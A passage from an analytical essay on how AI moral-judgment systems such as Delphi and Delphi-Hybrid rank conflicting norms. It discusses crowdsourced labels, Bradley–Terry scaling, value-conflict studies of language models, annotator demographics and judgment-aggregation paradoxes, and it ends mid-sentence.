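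Judging the parts may also help explain the loss on ordinary cases. Reading a book and driving a car are both fine, but reading while driving is not. Suppose Delphi judges all three correctly and there are no paraphrases or rules. The negative verdict on the whole contradicts both of the others. Keeping all three judgments scores 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, and keeping only the negative one scores 3 + 2 = 5, so the solver could return either. If it keeps all three, the majority vote is two to one that reading while driving is acceptable. The vote counts each judgment once, so the greater weight of the whole description no longer helps.

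Paraphrasing also has limits. It might correct the verdict on the cat, since two of the three descriptions already got negative answers. It would help less with another inconsistency that Jiang and colleagues report, in which practising the drums was "okay" at 12:00pm and 12:15pm but "rude" at 12:30pm. A paraphrase has to keep the time, so the system would never compare the three verdicts.

### What the weights measure

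In Ross's account, a duty has weight because it matters morally, but the weights in Delphi-Hybrid reflect how useful each source of judgments was for predicting people's answers. Jiang and colleagues chose 3, 1 and 1 because these values worked well on development data, the examples they used to adjust the system. Giving Delphi's verdict a weight of 3 and a rule a weight of 1 therefore doesn't imply that a crowdworker's opinion is three times as important as the prohibition on killing.

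All the rules have the same weight, so "do not kill" has no built-in priority over "obey the law". Suppose a driver breaks the speed limit to get a dying passenger to hospital. Most people would say that saving a life matters far more than obeying a traffic regulation, but in the objective function, a rule that supports the rescue and a rule that condemns the speeding each count as 1. If the system favors the rescue, it must be because of Delphi's judgments, the counts of words or the number of other rules on each side.

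A principle can gain influence if it has more nodes in the graph. Two versions of "do not kill" that agree, for example, have a combined weight of 2. Jiang and colleagues note that the number of nodes for each principle depends on "engineering details". A programmer who wrote a third version of the rule to obey the law, perhaps to catch more kinds of crime, would make the law count for more in every conflict that all three versions cover, even if nobody had decided that it should.

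The bear example shows how odd the results can be. One version of the killing rule gives a negative judgment and the other a neutral one, so they cancel out. The other neutral judgments come from the rules about law, pain and valency. The law rule is presumably neutral because COMET's inferences include nothing illegal. That is no reason to think the shooting was justified, but the judgment still counts towards the neutral verdict. The pain rule is also neutral, although a bullet would certainly hurt the bear.

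Some rules settle conflicts between norms by comparing counts of morally loaded words. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, an act is most likely neutral if its description implies "protect consciousness" more strongly than "do not kill", because saving lives may justify killing. It is reasonable to allow exceptions to a rule, but the number of words about rescue is a poor measure of how much good a rescue does. Killing one person to save a thousand and killing a thousand to save one could be described in nearly the same words. A user might satisfy the rule by describing an atrocity with enough language about protection, much like the trick that worked on Delphi.

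A designer could give "do not kill" a higher weight. With a weight of 10, the judgment would be kept despite nine contradictions, but it would still count as only one vote at the end. Giving it real priority would require changing the final step, for example by making any kept judgment against killing decisive. That would block the genocide whatever benefit a user attached to it. It would also condemn killing in self-defence unless the rule included that exception, and someone would then have to decide which exceptions to write.

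### Inspecting and changing the graph

Jiang and colleagues base their case for the hybrid partly on John Rawls's idea that principles and judgments about cases should correct each other. They also argue that its steps are easier to inspect and change than Delphi's parameters. The genocide graph, for example, shows that Delphi approved of achieving a greater good and condemned mass genocide, and that it condemned both paraphrases. If a rule causes a mistake, a programmer can edit that rule without retraining Delphi. Users could also adapt the rules to their own moral views. Jiang and colleagues accept that making a system easier to interpret often reduces its accuracy, and they consider a loss of 2.0 points small.

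Being able to trace a wrong verdict is an advantage, because Delphi alone gives no indication of which words caused one. But most of the judgments in the graph come from neural networks. The graph shows that Delphi judged the original neutral and the paraphrases negative, but not why. The rules also depend on COMET's inferences, so when COMET fails to infer that an act would hurt someone, a rule about pain doesn't apply. A programmer can trace the error to COMET, but correcting it would mean retraining or replacing COMET.

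The graph can also serve as the output when nobody needs a single verdict, as Jiang and colleagues point out. This would preserve more of a norm conflict than Delphi's usual phrase does. In the bear example, a user would see both that saving the child is good and that shooting the bear is bad. The final steps discard this information, and the solver drops an outweighed norm in the same way as a mistake. Delphi's neutral judgment of genocide was wrong, but the judgment that it is bad to shoot a bear may be true even when shooting is the right choice. In Ross's case, a solver that dropped the judgment against breaking the promise would also remove the man's reason to apologise.

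*Consistency Is Not Validity*, a 2026 project, uses a logic solver for a narrower task. Google's Gemma 4 model extracts moral dilemmas from texts and writes each one as logical statements about the situation and two competing duties. The solver then checks whether both duties can be satisfied. The duties have no weights, so the check can identify a conflict but can't rank the norms. The prompt also tells the model to make the duties mutually exclusive when it can, so some of the contradictions may come from the translation. For example, a conflict between honesty and kindness could be written as "tell your brother the truth about his speech" and "do not tell him the truth." Those duties can't both be satisfied, but his sister might be both honest and kind by praising a part she liked.

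## What can crowdsourced judgments show about which norm comes first?

Suppose the brother's wedding speech had nothing his sister could honestly praise, so she lies, and a crowdworker labels "lying to protect a loved one's feelings" as okay. The label shows that kindness took priority over honesty in this case. It doesn't show how much more the worker cares about kindness, or whether the worker weighed the two at all, because workers could settle the conflict in very different ways and still choose the same label.

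### Three explanations of one label

Let *h* be the hurt that a lie prevents and *l* the seriousness of the lie, and set both to 1 for the wedding speech. A person who weighs the two norms might judge the lie by

score = *a* × *h* − *b* × *l*

and call it okay if the score is zero or more. Here *a* is the weight of sparing people's feelings and *b* is the weight of honesty. Lenient weights might be *a* = 2 and *b* = 1, and strict weights *a* = 5 and *b* = 4. A third person might use no weights and simply follow a rule that lying is wrong except to protect a loved one's feelings. All three accept the sister's lie, but they disagree about other cases. The numbers below are invented.

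| The lie is about | *h* | *l* | Lenient weights | Strict weights | Exception rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The brother's speech | 1 | 1 | 1: okay | 1: okay | Okay |
| A stranger's speech | 0.6 | 1 | 0.2: okay | −1: wrong | Wrong |
| A speech the brother plans to give again | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5: okay | −1: wrong | Okay |
| The brother's talent, when he is about to quit his job to give speeches | 1 | 3 | −1: wrong | −7: wrong | Okay |

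The two sets of weights differ in their ratio. Multiplying both weights by ten would never change a verdict, because the score is zero or more whenever *a*/*b* is at least *l*/*h*. The original label therefore shows only that the worker's *a*/*b* is at least 1.

Varying the stakes narrows the range of possible ratios. If the same worker accepts the lie about repeating the speech but rejects the one about quitting the job, the ratio must be at least 1.5 and less than 3. These answers also count against the exception rule, which allows the lie no matter how serious it is. But adding "unless his job depends on it" would make the rule fit these answers, and a long enough list of exceptions will fit any set of verdicts.

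Graded ratings would help here. If honesty still counts when another norm outweighs it, people should rate the lie slightly lower than an honest compliment on a good speech. The exception rule gives no reason to expect a difference. However, people may use the scale differently, so one person's 4 out of 5 may be another's 3. Asking workers to choose between lying and telling the truth avoids this problem, and the share choosing each option roughly indicates how close the conflict is.

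A researcher could also ask whether the sister owes her brother anything afterwards, such as the truth once the wedding is over. A yes would suggest that her duty to be honest still applied but was outweighed. The researcher would need to interpret the answers carefully, because people often apologise out of politeness for things they had every right to do, such as declining an invitation.

Existing scores and weights can't replace such data. The score that multiplies judgment by agreement uses workers' ratings of each rule on its own, and the weights in Delphi-Hybrid reflect how well each source of judgments predicts people's answers.

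### Which of two actions is less ethical?

In *SCRUPLES*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2021) collected 32,766 Reddit posts about quarrels, along with readers' votes on who was in the wrong. They also gathered comparisons in a second collection, called Dilemmas, because norms differ in importance. For example, they write that it is good to say thank you but imperative not to harm others.

For the Dilemmas, software turned post titles into short phrases, such as "not offering to pick up my friend", and paired them at random. Five crowdworkers then said which action in each pair was less ethical. The workers had first passed a test that scored their reliability by how well they agreed with one another. Such a test removes careless workers but may also remove some with unusual opinions. Lourie and colleagues put the collection's size at 10,000, though Delphi's makers took 28,296 pairs from it.

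In one pair, all five workers thought it less ethical to tell a mother and grandmother to keep their toddler quiet in a library than to put parsley on a roommate's scrambled eggs. Few people would call either act seriously wrong, but the workers had to choose one. In another pair, the narrator either threatens someone who was harassing them at a poker table or orders more food than everyone else when another person is paying. All five workers thought ordering the extra food was less ethical. A threat is usually worse than bad table manners, so the harassment must have made a large difference. So the votes rank these two acts as described, not the general norms against threats and greed.

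The collection keeps the number of votes for each action, which most of Delphi's training data does not. A 5–0 vote and a 3–2 vote produce the same majority label, but the second suggests that the two acts are similarly bad or that people disagree about them. For example, workers split 3–2 over whether it was worse to make a roommate pay for food or to be hurt by a friend's abortion.

Lourie and colleagues designed their models to use this information. If an ordinary classifier gives an action a probability of 0.5, that could mean either that people are evenly divided or that the model can't reliably predict their judgments. Their models instead output two positive numbers, α₁ and α₂. The predicted share of votes for the first action is α₁/(α₁ + α₂), and a larger total means more confidence. The pairs (1, 1) and (50, 50) both predict an even split, but only the second does so with confidence.

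This change raised the F1 score of RoBERTa, a small language model, from 0.746 to 0.783 on the test pairs. On the development pairs it barely changed F1, and training an ordinary classifier on the average vote worked about as well. The improvement probably came more from keeping the votes than from the particular formula.

### From votes to a scale

Paired choices can place many actions on one scale, even if nobody compares every action with every other. The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each action *i* a score *s*(*i*) for how bad it is. The probability that a person picks *i* as worse than *j* is

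P(*i* worse than *j*) = exp(*s*(*i*)) / [exp(*s*(*i*)) + exp(*s*(*j*))]

The difference between two scores is then the logarithm of the odds. Suppose that 80% of people think reading a friend's diary is worse than interrupting a speech, and 90% think hitting a stranger is worse than reading the diary. The odds are 4 to 1 and 9 to 1. If interrupting has a score of 0, the diary has a score of ln 4 ≈ 1.39, and hitting has a score of 1.39 + ln 9 ≈ 3.58. The model predicts odds of 36 to 1, or a probability of about 97%, that a person will think hitting is worse than interrupting, although nobody has compared those two acts.

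The prediction assumes that badness is a single quantity. If most people thought the first act worse than the second, the second worse than the third, and the third worse than the first, no set of scores would fit their judgments. Adding 10 to every score also leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the scale has no natural zero and can't show where acts stop being acceptable.

One of the simpler models that Lourie and colleagues tested adds up scores for the words and short phrases in each action and uses the difference between the totals to set the odds. Its F1 score was 0.643, compared with about 0.5 for guessing and 0.804 for people predicting the majority judgment. Scoring words and short phrases therefore gets a model nearly halfway from guessing to human performance. RoBERTa, at 0.783, covers most of the remaining distance.

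Scores for individual actions would be much less reliable. Each action appears in at most two pairs, so in the training set its position depends on ten votes or fewer. A unanimous vote is also a problem for the formula, because odds of 5 to 0 imply an infinite gap. A model has to pool evidence from similar actions instead, so its scores depend partly on how it groups them.

Grouping cases by verb can mislead. Workers chose the action as less ethical in 73% of cases where the main verb was "lying", 73% for "stealing", 79% for "hitting" and 88% for "excluding". This ranks excluding people as worse than hitting them, but there are only 48 cases of hitting and 32 of excluding, and people who post about hitting someone may often have an excuse to mention. Workers also chose the action as less ethical in 66% of cases with "helping", presumably because many of the phrases are about *not* helping.

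### A worse breach can still be the right choice

A reliable scale of badness would be useful in some conflicts. Ross's man must either drive past an accident or miss a trivial meeting. Most people would presumably think it worse to drive past the accident, so choosing the less bad act gives the right answer, which is to miss the meeting.

This works because each act is about as bad in the conflict as it is on its own, which isn't always true. Workers who judged the acts separately would probably say that pushing a stranger to the ground is worse than failing to warn a stranger about a cyclist. But if a cyclist is about to hit someone and there is no time to shout, pushing that person out of the way is right, because the push protects the person it would otherwise have wronged.

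The Dilemmas can't show such changes, because the two actions in a pair come from different posts about different people. The workers never had to decide what someone should do. Lourie and colleagues note that the random pairing makes comparisons harder and that often neither action is clearly worse.

They also looked for signs that each person has their own way of weighing a few basic concerns, such as harm and fairness. If so, a person's answers to some questions should help predict their answers to others. They showed 20 pairs to 1,000 more workers and fitted a model that gave each worker a position on one or more hidden dimensions. The model explained the answers little better than one that treated them as unrelated. This is weak evidence against stable personal weights, since they tested only a linear model on 20 random pairs, but it doesn't support the idea that such weights are easy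 to recover from people's choices.

### Delphi's relative mode

Jiang and colleagues trained Delphi to compare actions using the pairs, with the labels reversed so that in this relative mode it picks the *more* acceptable of two actions. In one training example, going to bed earlier than a roommate is labeled more acceptable than being dishonest with one's parents about university. The examples record only which action won, so a 3–2 vote looks the same as a 5–0 vote.

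Delphi chose correctly in 77.8% of pairs. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 51.8%, and GPT-3 scored between 52.6% and 55.0%, depending on the number of worked examples in its prompt. Jiang and colleagues put these results in an appendix because Delphi is not intended for comparing actions.

RoBERTa is a better benchmark than GPT-3. It has about 355 million parameters to Delphi's 11 billion, and it reached an F1 score of 0.783 after training on the pairs alone. F1 and accuracy should be close here because the two answers are almost equally common. Training on more than a million additional judgments therefore seems to have given Delphi little or no advantage in comparing actions. Human performance is only slightly higher, at 0.804, which leaves little room for an advantage to appear. Still, one would expect this result if separate verdicts contain little information about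 how bad one act is relative to another.

The training also doesn't ensure that Delphi's modes agree. Delphi generates each answer separately, so it could label one action "okay" and another "wrong" in its free-form mode, then select the second as more acceptable when comparing the two. A Bradley–Terry model's comparisons can't contradict each other, because the model computes them all from the same scores.

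### What NormBank adds

Ziems and colleagues used the Dilemmas to test whether what a model learns from NormBank carries over to moral comparisons. They trained a small version of RoBERTa on NormBank, then on the Dilemmas, and averaged the results of five runs. They also tried replacing NormBank with CosmosQA, which has questions about cause and effect in everyday situations, and with SocialIQa, which has questions about people's motives and emotional reactions.

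| Training before the Dilemmas | Accuracy on the Dilemmas |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3% |
| CosmosQA | 67.4% |
| SocialIQa | 70.9% |
| NormBank | 71.1% |

The rise from 64.3% to 71.1% with NormBank probably comes mostly from general practice with everyday social situations, rather than from knowledge about which norms matter more. SocialIQa, which isn't a collection of norms, produced almost the same gain. NormBank's 0.2-point advantage amounts to about five pairs in a test of this size, and Ziems and colleagues do not report it as statistically significant.

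This is unsurprising, because no label in NormBank compares two breaches. The larger version of RoBERTa that Lourie's team used also scored well above 71.1% without any such preparation, so model size seems to matter more than the extra data.

The gain was also much smaller on the full Reddit stories, where norms compete. NormBank raised accuracy there from 68.3% to 68.7%, while SocialIQa scored 68.0%. Differences of less than a point are weak evidence about which norms take priority.

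### Two options in one situation

To learn which norm prevails, a researcher has to offer both options to the same person in the same situation. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) does this with the MoralChoice survey, which Shaw and colleagues later used in their tests with unrelated stories. The survey has 687 clear scenarios, such as a driver choosing whether to wait for a pedestrian or hit them, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as a terminally ill mother in constant pain asking her child to help her die. Labels list the rules each action would break, such as "do not kill".

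Scherrer and colleagues gave the survey to 28 language models and asked each question in six forms, using three templates and both orders of the options. Their main measure is the average probability of choosing an action across the six forms. An average of 50% could come from a model that is undecided in every form or from one that always chooses whichever option comes first. They therefore also measured how uncertain a model was within each form and how much its answers varied between forms.

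Most models followed common sense in the clear scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. A few had firm preferences even in the ambiguous ones, and GPT-4, two early Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 agreed with one another especially often. The results and models are old, but the design is still useful because it specifies which rules each choice breaks. However, the ambiguous scenarios have no agreed correct answer, so the survey measures the models' priorities but can't show whether people share them.

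### Counting the values behind a choice

Later studies mostly rank values, meaning broad aims such as honesty or safety that many norms can serve. In *DailyDilemmas*, Chiu, Jiang and Choi (2024) had GPT-4 turn actions from Social Chemistry 101 into 1,360 dilemmas with two options each. In one, a guest who dislikes the dinner a friend worked hard to prepare can eat it, which respects the friend's care, or refuse it, which is honest. GPT-4 also listed the values behind each option, 301 in all.

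When a model chooses an option, the values behind it count as selected and those behind the other option count as neglected. A value's score is the number of times the model selected it minus the number of times the model neglected it, adjusted for how often the value appears. If honesty supports the chosen option in seven dilemmas and the rejected option in three, its score before adjustment is +4.

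The six models tested shared some preferences, such as care over loyalty, but differed on others. GPT-4-turbo favoured truthfulness by 9.4%, while Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, chose against it by 9.7%. A model's choices could also conflict with its developer's stated principles. GPT-4-turbo favoured transparency over privacy and respect, although OpenAI's guidelines include protecting people's privacy.

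The scores have the same problem as a single verdict, because each choice involves several values. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) describes a dilemma from the dataset in which Emma must decide whether to disclose her health status publicly. Disclosure is linked to honesty, vulnerability, courage, empathy, compassion and love, and silence to self, independence and privacy. A model that chooses disclosure gains a point for each of the six values, even if only compassion affected its answer. Comparing many dilemmas with different combinations of values could separate their effects, but adding up the points does not. GPT-4 also wrote the dilemmas and the lists of values, so the ranking partly depends on which values GPT-4 listed for each dilemma.

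### Reporting a friend to the police

Even with the same two options, the answer can depend on the question. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) tests the conflict between loyalty and reporting a crime with three questions: is it right to report the crime, do people report it, and do you report it?

The study varies how serious the crime is and how close the witness is to the offender. The crime ranges, for example, from a shove in a hallway to a beating that breaks bones, and the witness ranges from a stranger to a close relative. With three types of crime and several wordings, this gives 1,296 prompts. Six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered each prompt three times.

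On average, the models answered in more than 90% of cases that reporting the crime was right, and about as often that they would report it themselves. They predicted that people would report it only about half the time. For example, when a witness sees a best friend burgling a house, o3-mini answered that reporting is right but that people don't do it. Reporting became less likely in closer relationships and more likely for worse crimes, and the relationship mattered most in the predictions about people.

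The first question asks about an injunctive norm and the second about a descriptive one, so someone can consistently think that people should report their friends and that they rarely do. But the two answers imply different rankings of loyalty and law, and an ambiguous label such as NormBank's "expected" could support either ranking.

The models' predictions may also be wrong. As a check, the study compares them with four people's judgments of 80 scenarios, but those people judged whether the witness *should* report the crime, while the models predicted what people *do*. Agreement would not show that the predictions are accurate. The study also identifies values by counting words in the models' explanations, which is another limitation. It counts "theft" as a sign of fairness, for instance, although in a story about burglary the word may only describe what happened.

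### Does any ranking survive a change of context?

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest test of this question in *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*. They measured ten values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's work, including security, tradition, conformity and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). Ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, first answered a 40-item questionnaire in which no values conflict, then 1,440 questions about value conflicts, such as whether a government should monitor all data to prevent terrorism. GPT-4o rated from 1 to 6 how closely each answer fitted each value.

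The models' priorities changed between the questionnaire and the conflicts. Tradition gained 0.78 points relative to the other values and rose in all ten models, while conformity lost 0.99 points and fell in nine. Zhang and colleagues then added pressure to the conflicts by demanding an immediate choice, ruling out compromise and warning that delay would cause a systemic failure. Under this pressure, tradition lost 0.54 points and conformity gained 0.33, partly reversing their earlier shifts, and security rose in all ten models.

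These scores are relative, so when one value falls, others must rise even if the models express them as before. But that can't explain why tradition and conformity moved in opposite directions both times.

Assigning a role had a larger effect. Compared with having no role, the models supported a value more when arguing as someone who favoured it and less when arguing as an opponent. This order held strictly for 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value, and the average gap between supporter and opponent was 2.46 points. In a further test, when GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max were instructed to treat one value as the supreme principle, that value always came first, even if it normally came last.

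In 2024, Chiu and colleagues found that such instructions did not effectively steer GPT-4-turbo. Newer models may follow them better, or the 2026 wording may have been more forceful. In either case, following the instruction doesn't show that a model's own priorities have changed. The effects of pressure are better evidence of a change, because the pressure prompt doesn't specify which value should take priority.

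Without special instructions, the two models ranked the ten values in fairly similar orders, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Both put security, universalism, benevolence (care for the people one is close to) and self-direction in the top four, though not in the same order. So there seems to be a rough default order, at least for these two models.

However, the design can't show whether models put a moral rule before a convention. The questions set conformity and tradition, the values closest to convention, only against self-direction, stimulation and pleasure. They set universalism and benevolence only against power and achievement. No question sets a value from the first group against one from the second, so a Bradley–Terry model could not put all ten values on a common scale. Zhang and colleagues can rank them together only because GPT-4o scored each value separately. When universalism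 ranks above conformity, the models' answers fitted universalism in one set of conflicts better than they fitted conformity in another.

A ranking that changes with context isn't necessarily defective, since Ross also left most conflicts to be judged case by case. The pressure prompt also adds a threat of failure, which might reasonably make security more important. A change in ranking would be harder to justify if the prompts differed only in tone.

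Zhang and colleagues tested something close to this by inviting the models to criticise each value. The models then evaluated most values negatively, but all ten remained neutral or positive about universalism and self-direction. This is the most stable result in the study, but it concerns whether models endorse a value, not what they do when it conflicts with another. Under pressure, seven of the ten models gave self-direction lower priority.

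## Whose judgments are these, and do they say how a machine should act?

A model trained on crowdworkers' judgments can at best rank norms as those crowdworkers do. The norm Delphi puts first therefore depends partly on who wrote and labelled its training data, and partly on how conflicting answers were combined into one verdict.

### The people behind the labels

Jiang and colleagues list what the makers of Delphi's source datasets reported about their workers.

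| | Social Chemistry 101 | Moral Stories | Social Bias Frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 89% | 77% | 82% |
| Women | 55% | 49% | 55% |
| Bachelor's degree | 44% | 42% | Not given |
| Link to the US | 94% had spent ten years or more there | 98.5% lived there | Not given |

They have no such figures for ETHICS or Scruples. Social Chemistry 101 matters most, because it supplies most of the Commonsense Norm Bank. Only 137 people helped build it, and about 15 of them were not white. Its 292,000 rules of thumb average more than 2,000 per participant, or nearly 9,000 training examples per participant after templates multiplied the rules. A few prolific workers with firm views on family loyalty could noticeably affect what Delphi learned about it.

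Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi mainly reflects the social expectations of the 21st-century United States. Delphi correctly calls greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek "normal" in France and "rude" in Vietnam, but it also calls eating with the left hand in India "normal", although many people there find it offensive. Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026) note in *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* that small talk on public transport is normal in the US, while Danes generally avoid it unless the train is late. Conventions like these would be expected to vary between countries. People also differ, even within one country, in how they rank moral concerns.

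### What Delphi's answers put first

Fraser and colleagues used two questionnaires to find out which concerns Delphi's answers favour. The first has 44 statements about what makes an action right or wrong, and measures reliance on autonomy (personal rights and freedoms), community (duties to the group) and divinity (religion and purity). Autonomy scored highest, followed by divinity and then community. The second covers care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Care and fairness scored highest, and loyalty scored lowest.

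Psychologists have found a similar order among people who resemble the crowdworkers. Young Americans rely mainly on autonomy, and educated people tend to care less about loyalty, authority and purity. Liberals put care and fairness above the other three concerns, whereas conservatives value all five about equally. The crowdworkers came from Mechanical Turk, whose workers are more liberal on average than the US population, though nobody recorded these particular crowdworkers' politics.

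Delphi's preference for care over loyalty is therefore best understood as a product of which workers were sampled. Older or more conservative workers would probably have written more rules favouring loyalty, and a model trained on those rules might be less willing to approve of reporting a relative to the police. Both models could predict their own workers' judgments equally well, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer one ranking to the other.

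The evidence that the sample produced the ranking is indirect, because nobody has retrained Delphi on labels from a different group. The Reddit quarrels in the data may also overrepresent questions of personal freedom, and Delphi's makers changed the model after its release. An early version responded to "Aborting a baby" with "It's murder", while the version that Fraser and colleagues tested responded with "It's acceptable". In a 2021 poll they cite, 59% of Americans thought abortion should be legal in all or most cases and 39% thought it should be illegal, so either verdict leaves out the views of many Americans. The questionnaires also score each concern separately, so they show which concerns Delphi's answers emphasise, but not which would prevail in a particular conflict.

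Jiang and colleagues cite experiments in which philosophical intuitions were surprisingly stable across demographic groups. That may well be true of many individual cases, such as whether to help an accident victim. But people who agree on those cases could still disagree about priorities, which matter most when two norms conflict.

### Three consistent people and an inconsistent majority

A perfectly representative sample would still leave the problem of combining answers. Suppose three annotators consider a promise that someone wants to break. All three accept that breaking a promise is wrong if and only if the promise is binding and keeping it would be harmless.

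| | Does the promise bind? | Is keeping it harmless? | Is breaking it wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person's answers are consistent. Ben thinks the promise is outweighed, as it was for Ross's man at the accident. Carla thinks it is cancelled, as if the friend had telephoned to release him. But the majority answers are that the promise binds, that keeping it is harmless and that breaking it is not wrong. Together, these answers violate the principle all three people accept.

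The final label depends on which questions the researchers put to a vote. Breaking the promise gets the label "wrong" if they take a vote on the first two questions and then apply the principle, but "not wrong" if they take a vote only on the verdict. Most of Delphi's source data record only a verdict, so they don't show this contradiction. They also don't show that Ben and Carla disagree about whether the promise still matters at all, and so about whether an apology is due.

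Legal scholars called this problem the doctrinal paradox, because it can arise when several judges decide a case together. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can always produce a complete and consistent set of collective answers if it accepts any combination of consistent individual opinions, treats all the people alike, and settles every question by the same rule, using only the answers to that question. For instance, requiring three quarters of the votes would leave all three questions about the promise unanswered.

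*A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows an exception. Majority voting gives consistent answers if the annotators can stand in a line so that, on every question, all those who say yes are on one side and all those who say no are on the other. Ana, Ben and Carla can't do this because each of them disagrees with the other two on one question, so whoever stands in the middle would separate two people who gave the same answer. If Carla had answered no to all three questions, the order Ana, Ben, Carla would work, and the majority answers would match Ben's. Majority answers are therefore more likely to be consistent when people differ only in how strict they are than when they reach the same verdict for different reasons.

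Adding annotators can make the problem worse. There are four consistent ways to answer the three questions. If each is equally likely, three random annotators produce the contradiction in 6 out of 64 cases, or about 9%. For a very large crowd, the figure approaches 25%. Real answers aren't random, so these numbers are only an illustration.

Most rules in Social Chemistry 101 were labelled by only one person, so there was usually no vote before Delphi was trained. But training on conflicting answers has an effect similar to voting, because the model outputs the more probable answer. A model that learned the three annotators' answers perfectly would therefore reproduce all three majority answers, including the contradiction.

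Majority voting can't explain all of Delphi's contradictory answers. For example, Delphi rejected both the claim that following tradition can never be wrong and the claim that it may be wrong. A consistent annotator who rejects the first claim must accept the second, so if most consistent annotators rejected the first, most would have accepted the second.

### Does predicting a judgment amount to making one?

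Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as a model of descriptive ethics. In their example, "people think abandoning babies is bad" is descriptive, while "abandoning babies is bad" is prescriptive. Talat and colleagues disagreed in their 2021 response and again in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022). They argue that because a moral judgment ranks some actions or states of the world above others, a system built to produce such judgments can't avoid creating and reinforcing norms. If Delphi were meant only to describe opinion, they add, its makers should have compared their method with established ones such as surveys and behavioural experiments.

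In reply, Jiang and colleagues compare Delphi with the World Values Survey, which has collected the moral views of thousands of people since 1981. The survey's organisers report which opinions are most common without endorsing them. Claiming that people ought to follow Delphi's answers would require further arguments, which Jiang and colleagues say they don't offer. But they concede that their evaluation uses prescriptive standards, including majority votes and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

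The reply is right about prediction in general, since a pollster who predicts that voters will reject a proposal has not voted against it. But a survey report states what share of people hold an opinion, who they are, and when they answered. Delphi prints "it's wrong" with none of this. According to Carnegie Council, its makers also initially billed it as a "moral machine". The output "most of these US crowdworkers would call it wrong" would be much closer to a survey report.

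How people use a prediction matters more than how they phrase it. In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues attached Delphi to a program that writes short stories. The program generated several candidates for each new sentence, and Delphi scored them by subtracting the probability of a negative judgment from that of a positive one. The program then usually kept the highest-scoring candidate. Human raters scored these stories 12% to 31% higher than the best alternatives on qualities such as care and fairness. The crowdworkers' predicted opinion decides what the program writes, so it works as an instruction even if it is described as a prediction.

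Such uses also make it unclear who is responsible. Talat and colleagues point out that crowdworkers can answer for their own judgments but do not control the new ones a model makes from them. The model cannot be held responsible either. EU data protection law lets people challenge some automated decisions, but a moral prediction inside a larger system would be hard to find, let alone challenge. Jiang and colleagues agree that Delphi should not give moral advice or serve as an authority, so this part of the dispute is mostly about whether disclaimers and regulation can prevent such uses.

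### The weight of an ox

Talat and colleagues also argue that an average of opinions has no moral authority. They contrast it with a famous contest in which the average guess of an ox's weight was very close. An ox has one weight, which anyone can check on a scale, but there is no comparable way to check a moral answer.

Jiang and colleagues use a similar example for a different purpose. The average of many guesses about the number of marbles in a jar can be better than most single guesses. Without taking a side, they say that people who believe in objective moral truths could hope that averaging judgments works the same way, while those who don't could treat the average as a first draft of a morality that humans construct.

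The hope depends on what kind of mistakes people make. Suppose each guess contains an error *b* that everyone shares, plus an independent personal error with an average of zero and variance σ². The expected squared error of the average of *n* guesses is then

*b*² + σ²/*n*

More guesses shrink the second term but not the first. The average worked for the ox because the crowd had little shared error. In ethics, shared errors can be large. Talat and colleagues mention past justifications of slavery and present-day prejudice against Roma people, which most people in some parts of Europe hold. A model trained on labels from such a place could learn the prejudice, and collecting more labels there would not remove it.

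The argument from averaging is therefore weak even if there are moral truths, especially on questions that divide groups or concern people the sample leaves out. Talat and colleagues call a moral system drawn from existing judgments "populism without democracy", because it appeals to majorities but gives nobody a chance to debate the result. Their historical examples support this criticism. Slavery, for instance, lost its respectability partly because a minority kept arguing against the common view.

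### Rawls's method and the half that Delphi completes

A third objection is that the data contain conflicting judgments. One would expect conflicts in a description of public opinion, but Talat and colleagues argue that a guide to conduct should not contradict itself. If they are right, the diversity that Jiang and colleagues present as a strength is a defect in such a guide.

Jiang and colleagues call this argument "philosophically mistaken". A finished moral theory has to be consistent, but the judgments that go into it don't. Scientists also start with measurements that disagree and correct them with better samples and theories.

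They model this process on the work of the philosopher John Rawls. In 1951 Rawls proposed collecting people's judgments about particular cases and looking for principles that explain them. He wanted considered judgments, which people make carefully and without a personal stake. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argued that ethics has to "work from both ends". People may have to change a principle that gives an unacceptable answer in some case, or give up a common judgment that conflicts with a principle of justice. Philosophers call the goal of these corrections reflective equilibrium.

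Ana, Ben and Carla could use this method on their contradictory majority answers. Ben might explain what harm he expects from keeping the promise, and Ana might change her mind and agree that keeping it would be harmful. Most of them would then hold that view, which is consistent with the majority's verdict. Or they might find a case in which breaking a binding promise seems fine even though keeping it would be harmless, and add an exception to their principle.

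This is a good answer to the objection that conflicting inputs make the project hopeless, but a weaker defence of Delphi, because Delphi does not carry out the method. Training adjusts the model to fit the labels, but no step rejects a label because it conflicts with a principle or revises a principle because of a label. Jiang and colleagues concede that Delphi doesn't resolve inconsistencies the way these theories require. They present it as the bottom-up half of Rawls's method and leave the top-down half largely to future work. Their later hybrid system adds principles, but it selects among judgments with fixed weights and does not revise the principles.

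The two sides agree more than their tone suggests. Reflective equilibrium requires people to give reasons and change their minds, and Talat and colleagues want moral debate to require the same. A large collection of judgments could inform that debate, as long as nobody treats it as the conclusion.

### Fifty answers to each rule

Researchers can preserve disagreement that a single label would hide by collecting many answers to the same question and keeping them all. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses the small part of Social Chemistry 101 that has such answers. For each of its 400 rules, 50 workers from a pool of 100 US workers estimated what portion of people would agree.

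Galarnyk and colleagues measured agreement between the workers with Krippendorff's alpha,

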